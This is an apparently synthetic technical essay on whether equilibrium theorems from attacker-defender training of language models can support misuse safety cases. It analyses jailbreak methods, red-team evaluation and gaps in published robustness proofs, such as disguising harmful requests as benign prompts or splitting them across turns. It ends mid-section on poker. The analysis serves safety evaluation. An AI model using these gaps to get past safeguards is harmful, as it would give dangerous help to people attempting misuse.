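# Game-theoretic robustness results as evidence in misuse safety cases

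## Misuse safety cases and the attacker-defender game

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military equipment, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have been working out how to write them for language models. A misuse safety case concerns the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to help cause serious harm. It relies on safeguards meant to keep such people from using the model's dangerous abilities, typically training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and banning accounts.

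Attackers get around safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for nearly any harmful request, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Developers now stack several safeguards and have made models harder to break, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attackers still succeed at a high rate. A developer who wants to argue that a deployed model is hard to misuse therefore needs evidence about how hard it is to jailbreak. The obvious way to get that evidence is to pay skilled people to try to jailbreak the model.

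Some researchers have proposed another kind of evidence. They train a model against a second model that writes attacks, treat the contest as a mathematical game, and prove that if the two reach an equilibrium, the defending model answers safely. Whether such a proof is better evidence than a list of failed attacks depends on what the safety case has to establish and on what the game leaves out.

### Where safety cases come from

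*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957 and had to produce them by law from 1965. Other industries followed after their own disasters. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to companies. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes on the platforms.

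Early safety cases were long narratives about a design. Structured safety cases date from the late 1970s, when the UK was considering an American reactor type whose shutdown system relied on computers. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. The modern form of this argument is a hierarchy, with one claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and evidence at the bottom. Rushby stresses that most steps in the hierarchy are inductive, meaning that the evidence gives strong reason to believe a claim without proving it. A theorem can supply a deductive step, but the step from the theorem's assumptions to the deployed system is still inductive.

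The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, quoted on the *Safety Case* page of ASEMS, the ministry's online safety guidance. It defines a safety case as an argument and a body of evidence that together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to the most capable AI models and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sample objective, the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer assesses it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.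 Buhl and colleagues also report the long-standing criticism that a safety case can give false assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence for how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think well of them.

Misuse fits awkwardly into this tradition. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026) points out that safety engineers usually study the harm a system does when people use it as intended, and set adversaries aside. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, add that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, despite attempts to join them. Adversaries matter for evidence because engineers can estimate how often a corroding pipe will fail from the record of earlier pipes, whereas a person attacking a language model can read about the defence and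 try something that is not in the record.

Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases tend to conclude a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft makers instead base their case on engineering decisions made throughout an aircraft's development, with test flights as one step among many. By that standard, a game-theoretic result about how the developer trained the defence has an appeal that a clean test report lacks. But nobody in AI is close to the aviation standard yet. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

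### The claim tree of an example misuse case

There are two main ways to argue that a model is hard to misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes an inability case, in which the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all, from a control case, in which the model could do it but the developer's measures prevent it. Jailbreaks are central to the control case but hardly matter to the inability case. The most detailed public example of a control case is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this example as one of several ways to connect safeguard tests to release decisions.

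Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, would give real help towards some large-scale harm. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and a misuse attempt counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it. The safety case must show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold T. They use X for a class of risks and Y for one pathway to harm within it, because they leave the specifics to experts in each field.

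The table below lists the claims. The red team is the group the developer authorises and pays to break the safeguards. In the main evaluation, the red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past all the safeguards except account bans. This produces curves plotting the number of requests it gets fulfilled against time spent. The uplift model turns those curves into an estimate of added risk.

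| Claim | What it states | Support offered | Does it need evidence about jailbreak difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in class X above T | C1, C2 and C3 | Yes, through C2 and C3 |
| C1 | The assistant could raise risk that far only through pathway Y | Experts' reading of dangerous-capability tests | No |
| C2 | With safeguards in place and policies followed, risk through Y stays under T | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 | Yes, through C2.2 and C2.3 |
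| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing risk climb | Written policies | No |
| C2.2 | The evaluations put a conservative bound on risk one month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 | Yes |
| C2.2.1 | The main evaluation is conservative: the safeguards are at least as effective as it indicates | Four narrower claims about the test | **Yes, most directly** |
| C2.2.2 | Separate tests, such as the one for account bans, are conservative | A second red team and expert judgement | Partly: evading a ban is a different skill |
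| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert judgement | No: difficulty is an input |
| C2.2.4 | The uplift model bounds the risk that would build up over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working | Expert judgement of simulations | No: it assumes they have failed |
| C2.3 | The forecast bound is below T | The numbers from C2.2 | **Yes, as a number** |
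| C3 | Safeguards stay in place and keep their effectiveness | Written policies; nobody outside seems able and motivated to remove them | **Yes, for attacks still to come** |

The argument depends mostly on C2.2.1. If the red team was weak, unmotivated, or given the wrong requests, the curves overstate how well the safeguards work, and every number above them in the tree is too low. The four claims beneath C2.2.1 (C2.2.1.2 to C2.2.1.5 in Clymer et al.) each rule out one way this could happen. The harmful requests must resemble those real attackers would make. The safeguards tested must be a conservative proxy for those deployed. Red team members must, on average, be more competent than individual novices, with at least comparable resources and good reason to try hard. The model must behave the same way in the test as in deployment.

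The claim about the red team requires that the developer not train the model on the red team's attacks, except through the same patching of known holes that will run in deployment. Otherwise the safeguards would overfit to that team. Attacker-defender training fits the defender to the attacking model by design, so the attacker's failure at the end of training cannot substitute for the failure of an independent red team, however skilled the attacker has become.

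In their summary of C3, Clymer and colleagues claim that safeguards will stay in place and maintain their effectiveness, but in the full version they claim that safeguards will stay in place or improve. The support they list, written policies and the absence of anyone able and motivated to remove the safeguards, fits only the full version, because a classifier can stay untouched on the developer's servers and still stop working when somebody publishes a new attack. They deal with that possibility mostly by planning for it. Under C2.2.4 they simulate a universal jailbreak appearing in the middle of a deployment. With their example settings, risk takes about three months to cross T, which leaves time for the one-month correction promised in C2.1.

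The tree therefore requires that breaking the safeguards takes long enough and that the developer notices in time, not that the safeguards be unbreakable. Clymer and colleagues say that the approach suits harms that need many requests over days or weeks, and that it is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to do serious damage. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. For harms that take only a few answers, the developer would need something closer to a guarantee about every answer, which the equilibrium theorems seem to offer.

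### The game

In this game, an attacker writes a prompt and a defender answers it. A judge, in practice another model or a classifier, decides whether the result is harmful, and its score is the payoff. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the defender tries to maximize the score and the attacker tries to minimize it. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

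A strategy is a complete rule for playing, and it may include chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five. A player's best response is the strategy that scores highest against the other player's fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

In zero-sum games an equilibrium comes with a useful guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, when each side has a finite list of options and may randomise, it makes no difference whether the attacker or the defender has to commit to a strategy first. Write $u(x,y)$ for the attacker's expected payoff when the defender plays $x$ and the attacker plays $y$. Then

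$$v^* = \min_x \max_y u(x,y) = \max_y \min_x u(x,y).$$

The number $v^*$ is the game value, the payoff when both sides play optimally. A defender playing an equilibrium strategy holds every attacker in the game to $v^*$ or less, including attackers who know the strategy in advance. Any other defender may do worse, and exploitability measures how much worse:

$$e(x) = \max_y u(x,y) - v^*.$$

This is the one-sided form, which *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives for each player in a game written as a table of payoffs. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the two players' gaps into a single figure, which can be computed without knowing the game value because it cancels out of the sum. The attacker's gap doesn't matter for a safety case, though. A reviewer cares about the success rate of the best possible attacker against the defender, $\max_y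 u(x,y)$, which is the game value plus the defender's exploitability.

Finding that best attacker is hard. Timbers and colleagues explain that computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game, which is infeasible in two-player no-limit poker, with its roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Searching every prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) allows more than $10^{164}$ different prompts of 35 tokens. Researchers therefore train an approximate best response and report what it achieves. This gives only a lower bound, since the best attacker may do far better, and a safety case needs an upper bound.

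### Two attack styles and then a third

A small example shows what an equilibrium does and does not guarantee. Suppose a developer has two defences, such as classifiers, and picks one at random to screen each request. An attacker has two styles of attack, A and B, and knows the probability of each defence being picked but not which one will screen a given request. The payoff is the attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer.

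| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Defence 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the developer always uses defence 1, the attacker plays B and succeeds half the time. If the developer always uses defence 2, the attacker switches to A and succeeds 40% of the time. Mixing does better than either. Let $p$ be the share of requests that go to defence 1. Style A then succeeds with probability

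$$0.1p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 - 0.3p,$$

and style B with probability

$$0.5p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.3p.$$

The attacker will pick the style with the higher success probability, so the developer wants to make that probability as low as possible. It is lowest where the lines cross, at $p = 1/3$, and both styles then succeed with probability 0.3. The attacker can guarantee 0.3 against either defence by using A and B half the time each. Neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, so the developer's equilibrium strategy is to use defence 1 with probability 1/3 and defence 2 with probability 2/3, and the game value is 0.3.

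Exploitability is the success rate of a best-responding attacker minus the value of the game, which is 0.3. A best-responding attacker reaches 0.5 against defence 1 alone, so its exploitability is 0.2. For defence 2 alone it is 0.1, and for the equilibrium mix it is zero. A tester who knew only style A would see defence 1 fail one time in ten and the mix fail three times in ten, and would prefer defence 1. Defence 1 is the most exploitable of the three, but the tester would need style B to discover this, which makes the case a small example of the lower-bound problem.

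Now suppose somebody invents style C, which succeeds 90% of the time against both defences, and therefore against any mix of them. The developer's mix was an exact equilibrium, but only of the game with A and B. Solving the game again with C included does not help. The new value is 0.9, and the old mix has zero exploitability in the new game too. Low exploitability means that the defender does nearly as well as the available defences allow, which in this case still lets 90% of C attacks succeed.

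Even before C was found, a success rate of 0.3 per attempt was not a safe level. An attacker who can retry against a newly randomly chosen classifier each time has a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within ten attempts. Whether that matters depends on how many answers the harm requires, whether failed attempts lead to a ban, and the threshold T. The game includes none of these factors. They enter the claim tree through the evasion curves and the uplift model.

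The game for language models differs from the toy game in two ways that strengthen the defender's case. The attacker can use any prompt rather than just two styles, so in theory the game already includes new kinds of prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets* also proves that at equilibrium the defender's answer to any prompt is safe according to the judge's score, which is a stronger result than a low attack success rate. Style C can still succeed if it breaks the rules of the game, for instance by spreading a request over a long conversation when the game allows one prompt and one answer. It can also succeed if it is a legal move that the attacking model never found in training, in which case the two models may look settled without being at an equilibrium.

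An equilibrium result applies to a particular set of moves and a particular judge. The claims that need evidence about jailbreak difficulty are about other things. C2.2.1 is about whether a test with human attackers errs on the safe side, C2.3 is about how expected harm compares with a threshold, and C3 extends to attacks that do not exist yet. Which of these claims, if any, could an equilibrium result support?

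## What the published equilibrium theorems prove

An equilibrium theorem can support a claim in a safety case only if its premises hold for the deployed system and its conclusion is strong enough for the claim. Both conditions are fairly easy to check because the published proofs are short and use little beyond the definitions in the last section. In these proofs, unlike in the earlier examples, a high payoff is good for the defender, and the attacker tries to lower it.

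### The proof behind Self-RedTeam

Mickel Liu and colleagues present Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or benign seed request into a trickier prompt, and as the defender, it answers that prompt. A judge scores the answer between −1 and 1. For their Theorem 1, Liu and colleagues assume that every unsafe answer scores exactly −1 and every safe answer scores 0 or more. They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

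The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that attacker $A^*$ and defender $D^*$ are at an equilibrium, and that $D^*$ gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $a_0$, for a score of −1.
2. Imagine an attacker who sends $a_0$ every time. Against $D^*$, this attacker gets an average score of −1.
3. At an equilibrium, $A^*$ does at least as well against $D^*$ as any other attacker would. So $A^*$ must also hold $D^*$ to −1, the lowest score there is.
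4. Now imagine a defender who refuses everything. Refusals are safe, so this defender scores at least 0 against any attacker, including $A^*$.
5. $D^*$ could therefore gain at least 1 by switching to refusing everything. But at an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching, so step 1 was impossible.

The argument is valid. It even covers prompts that $A^*$ never sends, because step 2 lets the attacker switch to any prompt. However, each step depends on premises.

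| Premise | Where it enters | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The two players are at an equilibrium | Steps 1, 3 and 5 | Nothing follows |
| The game is zero-sum | Step 3 | $A^*$ may have other goals than a low score for the defender |
| The attacker may send one prompt every time | Step 2 | Good answers elsewhere can make up for the unsafe one |
| The defender gives a prompt the same answer every time | Steps 1 and 2 | Good answers to $a_0$ can make up for unsafe ones |
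| The defender may refuse everything | Step 4 | $D^*$ may have nothing better to switch to |
| A refusal scores 0 or more on every prompt, benign ones included | Step 4 | Switching to refusal may not pay |
| The judge gives every unsafe answer −1 | Step 1 | An unsafe answer that the judge misses counts as safe |

Liu and colleagues single out the premise about refusals and defend it by pointing out that reward models in safety training usually rate helpfulness as well as harm, so they rate a bare refusal as safe but low-quality. Step 5 needs only that a refusal beats an unsafe answer, and a refusal worth −0.5 would still beat −1. The value of zero matters if the judge gives partial marks to mildly harmful answers, because a refusal then has to beat those too. It also matters if the defender's answers vary from one try to the next.

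### Half of the answers can be unsafe

Language models normally sample their answers, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one try and dangerous help on the next. For such a defender, the attacker in step 2 gets the defender's *average* score on $a_0$. The rest of the proof goes through as before, but it now shows only that the average score on every prompt is at least $k$, the lowest score that a refusal can get. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers to some prompt are unsafe, at −1 each, and that the others score at most $s$. Then

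$$-p + (1-p)\,s \ \ge\ k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ \le\ \frac{s-k}{1+s}.$$

If a refusal scores 0 and a good safe answer scores 1, $p$ can be as high as one half. Raising the refusal score $k$ lowers this limit, to 5% at $k = 0.9$, but a defender who gets 0.9 for refusing has little reason to answer questions.

An equilibrium that reaches the 50% limit takes only two prompts to build. Prompt 1 is a plain request for dangerous instructions, and no answer to it is both safe and useful. Prompt 2 is a question about handling a hazardous chemical, which the defender can answer carefully or recklessly.

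| | Refusal | Safe, useful answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | does not exist | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends prompt 1. The defender refuses prompt 1 and tosses a coin on prompt 2, giving the safe, useful answer on heads and the unsafe one on tails. The attacker gets an average score of 0 from either prompt, so it gains nothing by switching. The defender already has the best possible score on prompt 1, and changing its answers to prompt 2 wouldn't affect its score because the attacker never sends that prompt. So this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer prompt 2 unsafely half the time. A user who sent prompt 2 twice would have a 75% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

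The coin toss is compatible with equilibrium only because the attacker never sends prompt 2. If prompt 2 arrived even once in a thousand games, the defender would do better by always answering it safely. In general, at an exact equilibrium of this game, the defender can be unsafe only on prompts that the attacker never sends. This gives a safety case little support, because people trying to misuse the deployed model may send prompts that the game's attacker never does, and the prompts that matter most are the ones nobody tried in training.

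The same calculation shows how little a bound on exploitability would add by itself. If a best-responding attacker can push the score at most $e$ below the game value, the average score on every prompt is at least $k - e$, and the limit becomes

$$p \ \le\ \frac{s-k+e}{1+s}.$$

With $k = 0$ and $s = 1$, a perfect equilibrium allows 50% unsafe answers, and an exploitability of 0.1 allows 55%. Almost all of this allowance comes from the scoring, so a reviewer who sees a small exploitability figure should ask how the game scored refusals, good answers and unsafe answers.

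### What subgame perfection adds

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that Self-RedTeam's theorem gives safety only on average, and proposes a stricter kind of equilibrium. MAGIC trains two separate models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. It treats the game as sequential, with the attacker moving first and the defender seeing the prompt before answering. The natural solution is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, which has two conditions. The defender's answers must be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker must choose the prompts that work best against this defender. The coin toss on prompt 2 fails the first condition, because the safe, useful answer scores +1 and the coin toss averages 0.

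Theorem 3.2 of Wen and colleagues has one premise, that every prompt has a refusal or other fallback answer that scores at least 0. It follows that every answer the equilibrium defender has any chance of giving also scores at least 0, and so is safe. To prove this, they fix a prompt and let $M$ be the highest score that any answer to it can get, which is at least 0 because the fallback scores at least 0. An optimal defender must average $M$, and it can do so only if every answer it might give scores $M$.

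This closes the gap, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the definitions. A safe answer is one that scores at least 0, and a subgame perfect defender gives a top-scoring answer to every prompt. So if every prompt has a safe answer, the defender's answers are all safe. The difficulty is all in obtaining such a defender.

The proof also never uses the second condition, which concerns the attacker. The theorem would hold equally for a defender trained alone on a fixed list of prompts, if its answers happened to be optimal on every possible prompt. In practice, the attacker helps find prompts on which the defender still does badly, but whether it finds enough of them is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer. Theorem 3.2 therefore gives a reviewer no reason to prefer a defender trained against an attacker over any other defender.

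The theorem is also difficult to apply to a real language model. The model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function that never outputs exactly zero, so unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, it has some chance of producing any text. Taken literally, the theorem would then require every possible text to be a safe answer, so a usable version has to allow for small errors. If the defender's average score on a prompt falls short of the optimum $M$ by $\delta$, and unsafe answers score −1, then at most a share $\delta/(1+M)$ of its answers to that prompt can be unsafe. This bound is much better than 50%, but using it requires knowing $\delta$ for prompts that nobody has tried. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they present their training procedure as an approximation.

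### The defender who may not refuse

Theorem 1 concerns an idealised payoff. The training reward in Self-RedTeam includes extra terms that are not zero-sum, which reward both players for keeping to a set format and the attacker for preserving the intent of the seed request. In Appendix B.1, Liu and colleagues propose treating these terms as rules that limit which strategies each player may use. Both players must follow the format, the attacker "must remain capable of producing benign prompts", and the defender must not refuse benign queries. The payoff within these rules is still zero-sum, and Liu and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 applies to the constrained game "verbatim".

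The published proof does not establish the result once a rule bars the defender from refusing benign queries. Step 4 has $D^*$ switch to refusing every query, which the rule forbids, so step 5 no longer reaches a contradiction.

Step 2 may have a problem as well. Under a loose reading of the attacker's rule, the attacker could send $a_0$ 99.9% of the time and a benign prompt otherwise, and the proof would barely change. Under a strict reading, half of the attacker's prompts would have to be benign, matching the even mix of harmful and benign seeds in training. Concentrating on $a_0$ then yields −1 on half of the prompts, while the defender can earn up to +1 on the other half. The average can be as high as 0, in which case refusing everything, which scores 0, no longer does better than $D^*$.

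Both problems can be fixed by replacing the defender who refuses everything with one who responds to benign prompts as $D^*$ does and refuses all others. This defender is allowed, and it does better than $D^*$ wherever $D^*$ was unsafe on a harmful prompt, which restores the contradiction. For benign prompts on which $D^*$ is unsafe, the fix also needs a safe answer that is not a refusal.

The selective refuser has to know which prompts are benign. If "benign" means whatever label the judge gives the prompt's text, such a defender exists in principle, because a table could list the judge's label for every text. The constrained theorem then holds for players who can use any such table. For a particular neural network, it is an open question whether any setting of its weights matches the judge on every disguised request. The repaired proof assumes that some available defender can already tell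 disguised harmful requests from innocent ones, which is the skill that the training is supposed to teach.

If "benign" refers to the intention behind the prompt, even the giant table fails, because a student and a poisoner can type the same question. MAGIC has a version of this problem. Wen and colleagues score refusals by whether the original seed request was safe, but the defender receives only the attacker's rewritten version. Two seeds with opposite labels could in principle be rewritten into the same prompt, and the defender's score would then depend on a label it cannot infer from the prompt.

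### A harmful answer that counts as safe

Appendix B.1 can also be read another way. Liu and colleagues turn only the extra terms for format and for preserving intent into penalties, so no penalty enforces the rule against refusing benign queries. Training instead discourages such refusals through the payoff itself, which is the sum of a harm score and a refusal score. The defender gets $+h$ if the judge finds its answer harmless and $-h$ if not. It also gets $+f$ for refusing a prompt that the judge labels harmful or for answering one that the judge labels benign, and $-f$ for the reverse. On this reading, a defender that refuses everything is allowed again, but whether Theorem 1 holds depends on the size of $h$ and $f$.

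| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Payoff | Payoff if $h = f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | $h-f$ | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | $-h-f$ | −1 |
| Benign | Harmless, helpful answer | $h+f$ | +1 |
| Benign | Refusal | $h-f$ | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful help | $f-h$ | **0** |

With equal weights, harmful help on a prompt that the judge labels benign scores exactly 0, which counts as safe in Theorem 1. Such cases are central to misuse because one way to jailbreak a model is to word a harmful request so that it looks innocent. If $f$ is larger than $h$, the defender scores higher by giving harmful help on such a prompt than by refusing. The theorem's premises hold for this payoff only if $h$ is larger than $f$, so that every refusal scores above zero and all harmful help scores below zero.

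Even with equal weights, equilibrium can guarantee more than Theorem 1 does if every prompt has some answer worth +1 to the defender. The game value is then +1, and an equilibrium defender must get +1 on every prompt, because the attacker would otherwise switch to a prompt where the defender gets less. That would rule out all harmful help, including occasional harmful answers from a defender that varies its answers.

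A single prompt without a +1 answer is enough to undo this. For example, the judge may label a well-disguised request benign, yet rate every real answer to it as harmful and every polite evasion as a refusal. The best available score is then 0, so the attacker can hold the game value to 0 by always sending this prompt. An equilibrium defender then needs to average only 0 on each of the other prompts, so it can give harmful help every time on prompts labelled benign and half the time on prompts labelled harmful.

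When $h$ is larger than $f$, refusing everything guarantees the defender at least $h-f$. The earlier averaging argument then shows that, at equilibrium, the judge rates at most a share $f/h$ of the answers to any prompt as harmful. If harm weighs ten times as much as refusal, the limit is 10%. A developer can therefore tighten the guarantee by giving less weight to needless refusals, as a high score for refusals did in the simpler game. A reviewer assessing a claim based on Theorem 1 would first need to know the two weights.

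### A game that is not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think that a zero-sum game is the wrong model. Their training method, AdvGame, aims for a defender that helps with benign requests and deflects harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker simply earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by confusing the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, that training would not find a good approximation of the equilibrium, and that the resulting defender would not be robust.

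Their attacker instead earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a benign one. Gibberish helps neither player. The attacker also cannot win by drifting off topic, because a judge rejects any rewritten prompt that loses the seed's meaning. This is a more realistic model of someone seeking dangerous help, who has no use for nonsense. It also means that Theorem 1 cannot be used here, because step 3 of its proof requires a zero-sum game.

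Theorem 1 treats the two players as independent, but in Self-RedTeam they share all their parameters, so changing one player's strategy may change the other's too. AdvGame uses two separate models because, Paulus and colleagues argue, a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium, but they do not give a safety theorem. Each player's reward includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, the model before training. If a player can freely set the probability of each answer to each prompt, this penalty makes the player's optimization problem strongly concave, so it has one best solution. The paper argues that the defender's best solution does not depend on the attacker. The attacker then has one best solution against that defender, and these two solutions form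 the unique equilibrium.

The equilibrium defender has an explicit formula. For a seed $s$ of class $c$ (harmful or benign), a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\pi^*(y \mid c,s,x) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(c,s,x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ is the defender's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In words, the defender starts from the answers the reference model would give and shifts probability towards those with high reward. It never rules out an answer completely if the reference model might have given it.

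This defender's safety depends on the judge and on the reference model it starts from. AdvGame's judge compares two answers, and the reward depends on how reliably it prefers one to the other. Paulus and colleagues set $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, if the judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one three times out of four, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A jailbreak that gets harmful help from the reference model 999 times in 1,000 would still work about 1.7% of the time at equilibrium. If a prompt makes the judge pick at random, the odds of a harmful answer don't change, and if it makes the judge prefer the harmful answer, training raises them. AdvGame's equilibrium can therefore be unsafe even when it is unique.

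The defender in the formula also has more information than the trained model. It knows the seed and the seed's class, so it knows whether the request is harmful. The trained defender sees only the prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer the rest. Its best answer to an ambiguous prompt therefore depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for harmful seeds and how often for benign ones. The uniqueness argument does not cover this defender, because it assumes that the defender's problem does not depend on the attacker. It also does not cover neural networks, whose parameters do not let them set each probability separately.

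### Guarantees for a neighbourhood of prompts

The theorems so far cover every prompt at once. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, consider only the prompts near the current point in a conversation. They model a jailbreak as a conversation of several turns. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker then chooses the next prompt. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and anything else is worth 0. Han and Zhu accept that solving the whole game is intractable, so they define a local equilibrium, which holds if the attacker has not yet succeeded and the average success rate of nearby prompts is at most a small number $\varepsilon$.

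A local equilibrium limits only the attacker's average gain from switching to a nearby prompt, whereas an ordinary equilibrium requires that no switch help the attacker, even one to the best nearby prompt. Suppose that the attacker's current prompt fails and one nearby prompt in 50 jailbreaks the model. The average success rate of nearby prompts is 2%, so a local equilibrium holds with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, but an attacker who finds a working prompt raises their success rate from 0 to 1. Even someone trying nearby prompts at random would have a better-than-even chance of finding a working one within 35 tries.

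Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates attacks on itself. It stores every prompt that succeeds, in simulation or in the actual conversation, and blocks any later prompt whose meaning is close to a stored one, as measured on numerical representations of the text. It therefore protects only within a fixed distance of jailbreaks already found. Han and Zhu describe a plot in which dense clusters of jailbreaks give way to scattered points as a "geometric certificate" of the equilibrium. But the plot reduces a space with many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, and each remaining point is a jailbreak that worked. In their hardest test on the model DeepSeek-V3, about 39 jailbreaks still succeeded in 200 rounds, down from 79 without the defence.

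In machine learning, a certificate usually means something stricter. The best-known example is randomized smoothing in image recognition, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. The certificate guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the result. This guarantee covers a precisely defined set of inputs, and anyone can check whether an altered picture belongs to that set. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. Its defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly disrupts some of the characters or words in each copy, and repairs the damage by paraphrasing, translating or correcting the spelling. The model answers all the copies, and the system refuses if most of the answers are refusals.

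Their theorem concerns $\alpha$, the probability that the model refuses a single disrupted copy of the prompt. The system refuses the prompt with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For a 95% chance of refusal, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.89 with 10 copies, or 0.62 with 100. The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its expected value. The result doesn't depend on an equilibrium or on any assumption about how the attacker behaves.

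But the guarantee covers a single prompt, applies only if that prompt's $\alpha$ is high enough, and does not identify which prompts qualify. An attacker will look for prompts with a low $\alpha$, and for those the vote makes refusal less likely. If the model refuses 40% of the disrupted copies, then with 100 copies the system refuses at most 14% of the time.

To extend their argument from one prompt to many, Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum rate of increase. The assumption is plausible for attacks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, because a few random edits will break them. It is much less plausible for a persuasive request in plain English, which can keep its meaning through a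 few typos and a paraphrase.

A developer can estimate $\alpha$ for any prompt by running the defence on it many times. They cannot similarly measure whether a defender is at equilibrium, because that would require knowing the best possible attack. The certificate's condition is therefore much easier to verify than the theorems', but checking it for a prompt amounts to testing that prompt.

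## Checks of equilibrium claims in poker, Go and security patrols

Poker and Go programmers have worked on measuring how far a player is from equilibrium for much longer than AI safety researchers have. They solved this problem completely in one game. In others, they built programs using methods that lead to an equilibrium in theory, but someone then found an opponent that beat those programs badly.

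The usual check is to freeze the defender, train an attacker against it, and measure how much the attacker wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a safety case needs an upper bound. A high lower bound still proves that the defender is far from equilibrium, but a reviewer cannot tell from a low one alone whether the defender is strong or the attacker is weak.

### A poker game small enough to check

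Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), Bowling, Burch and colleagues extend their 2015 *Science* article, which introduced Cepheus, a near-perfect strategy for the game. The game has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after removing those equivalent by symmetry.

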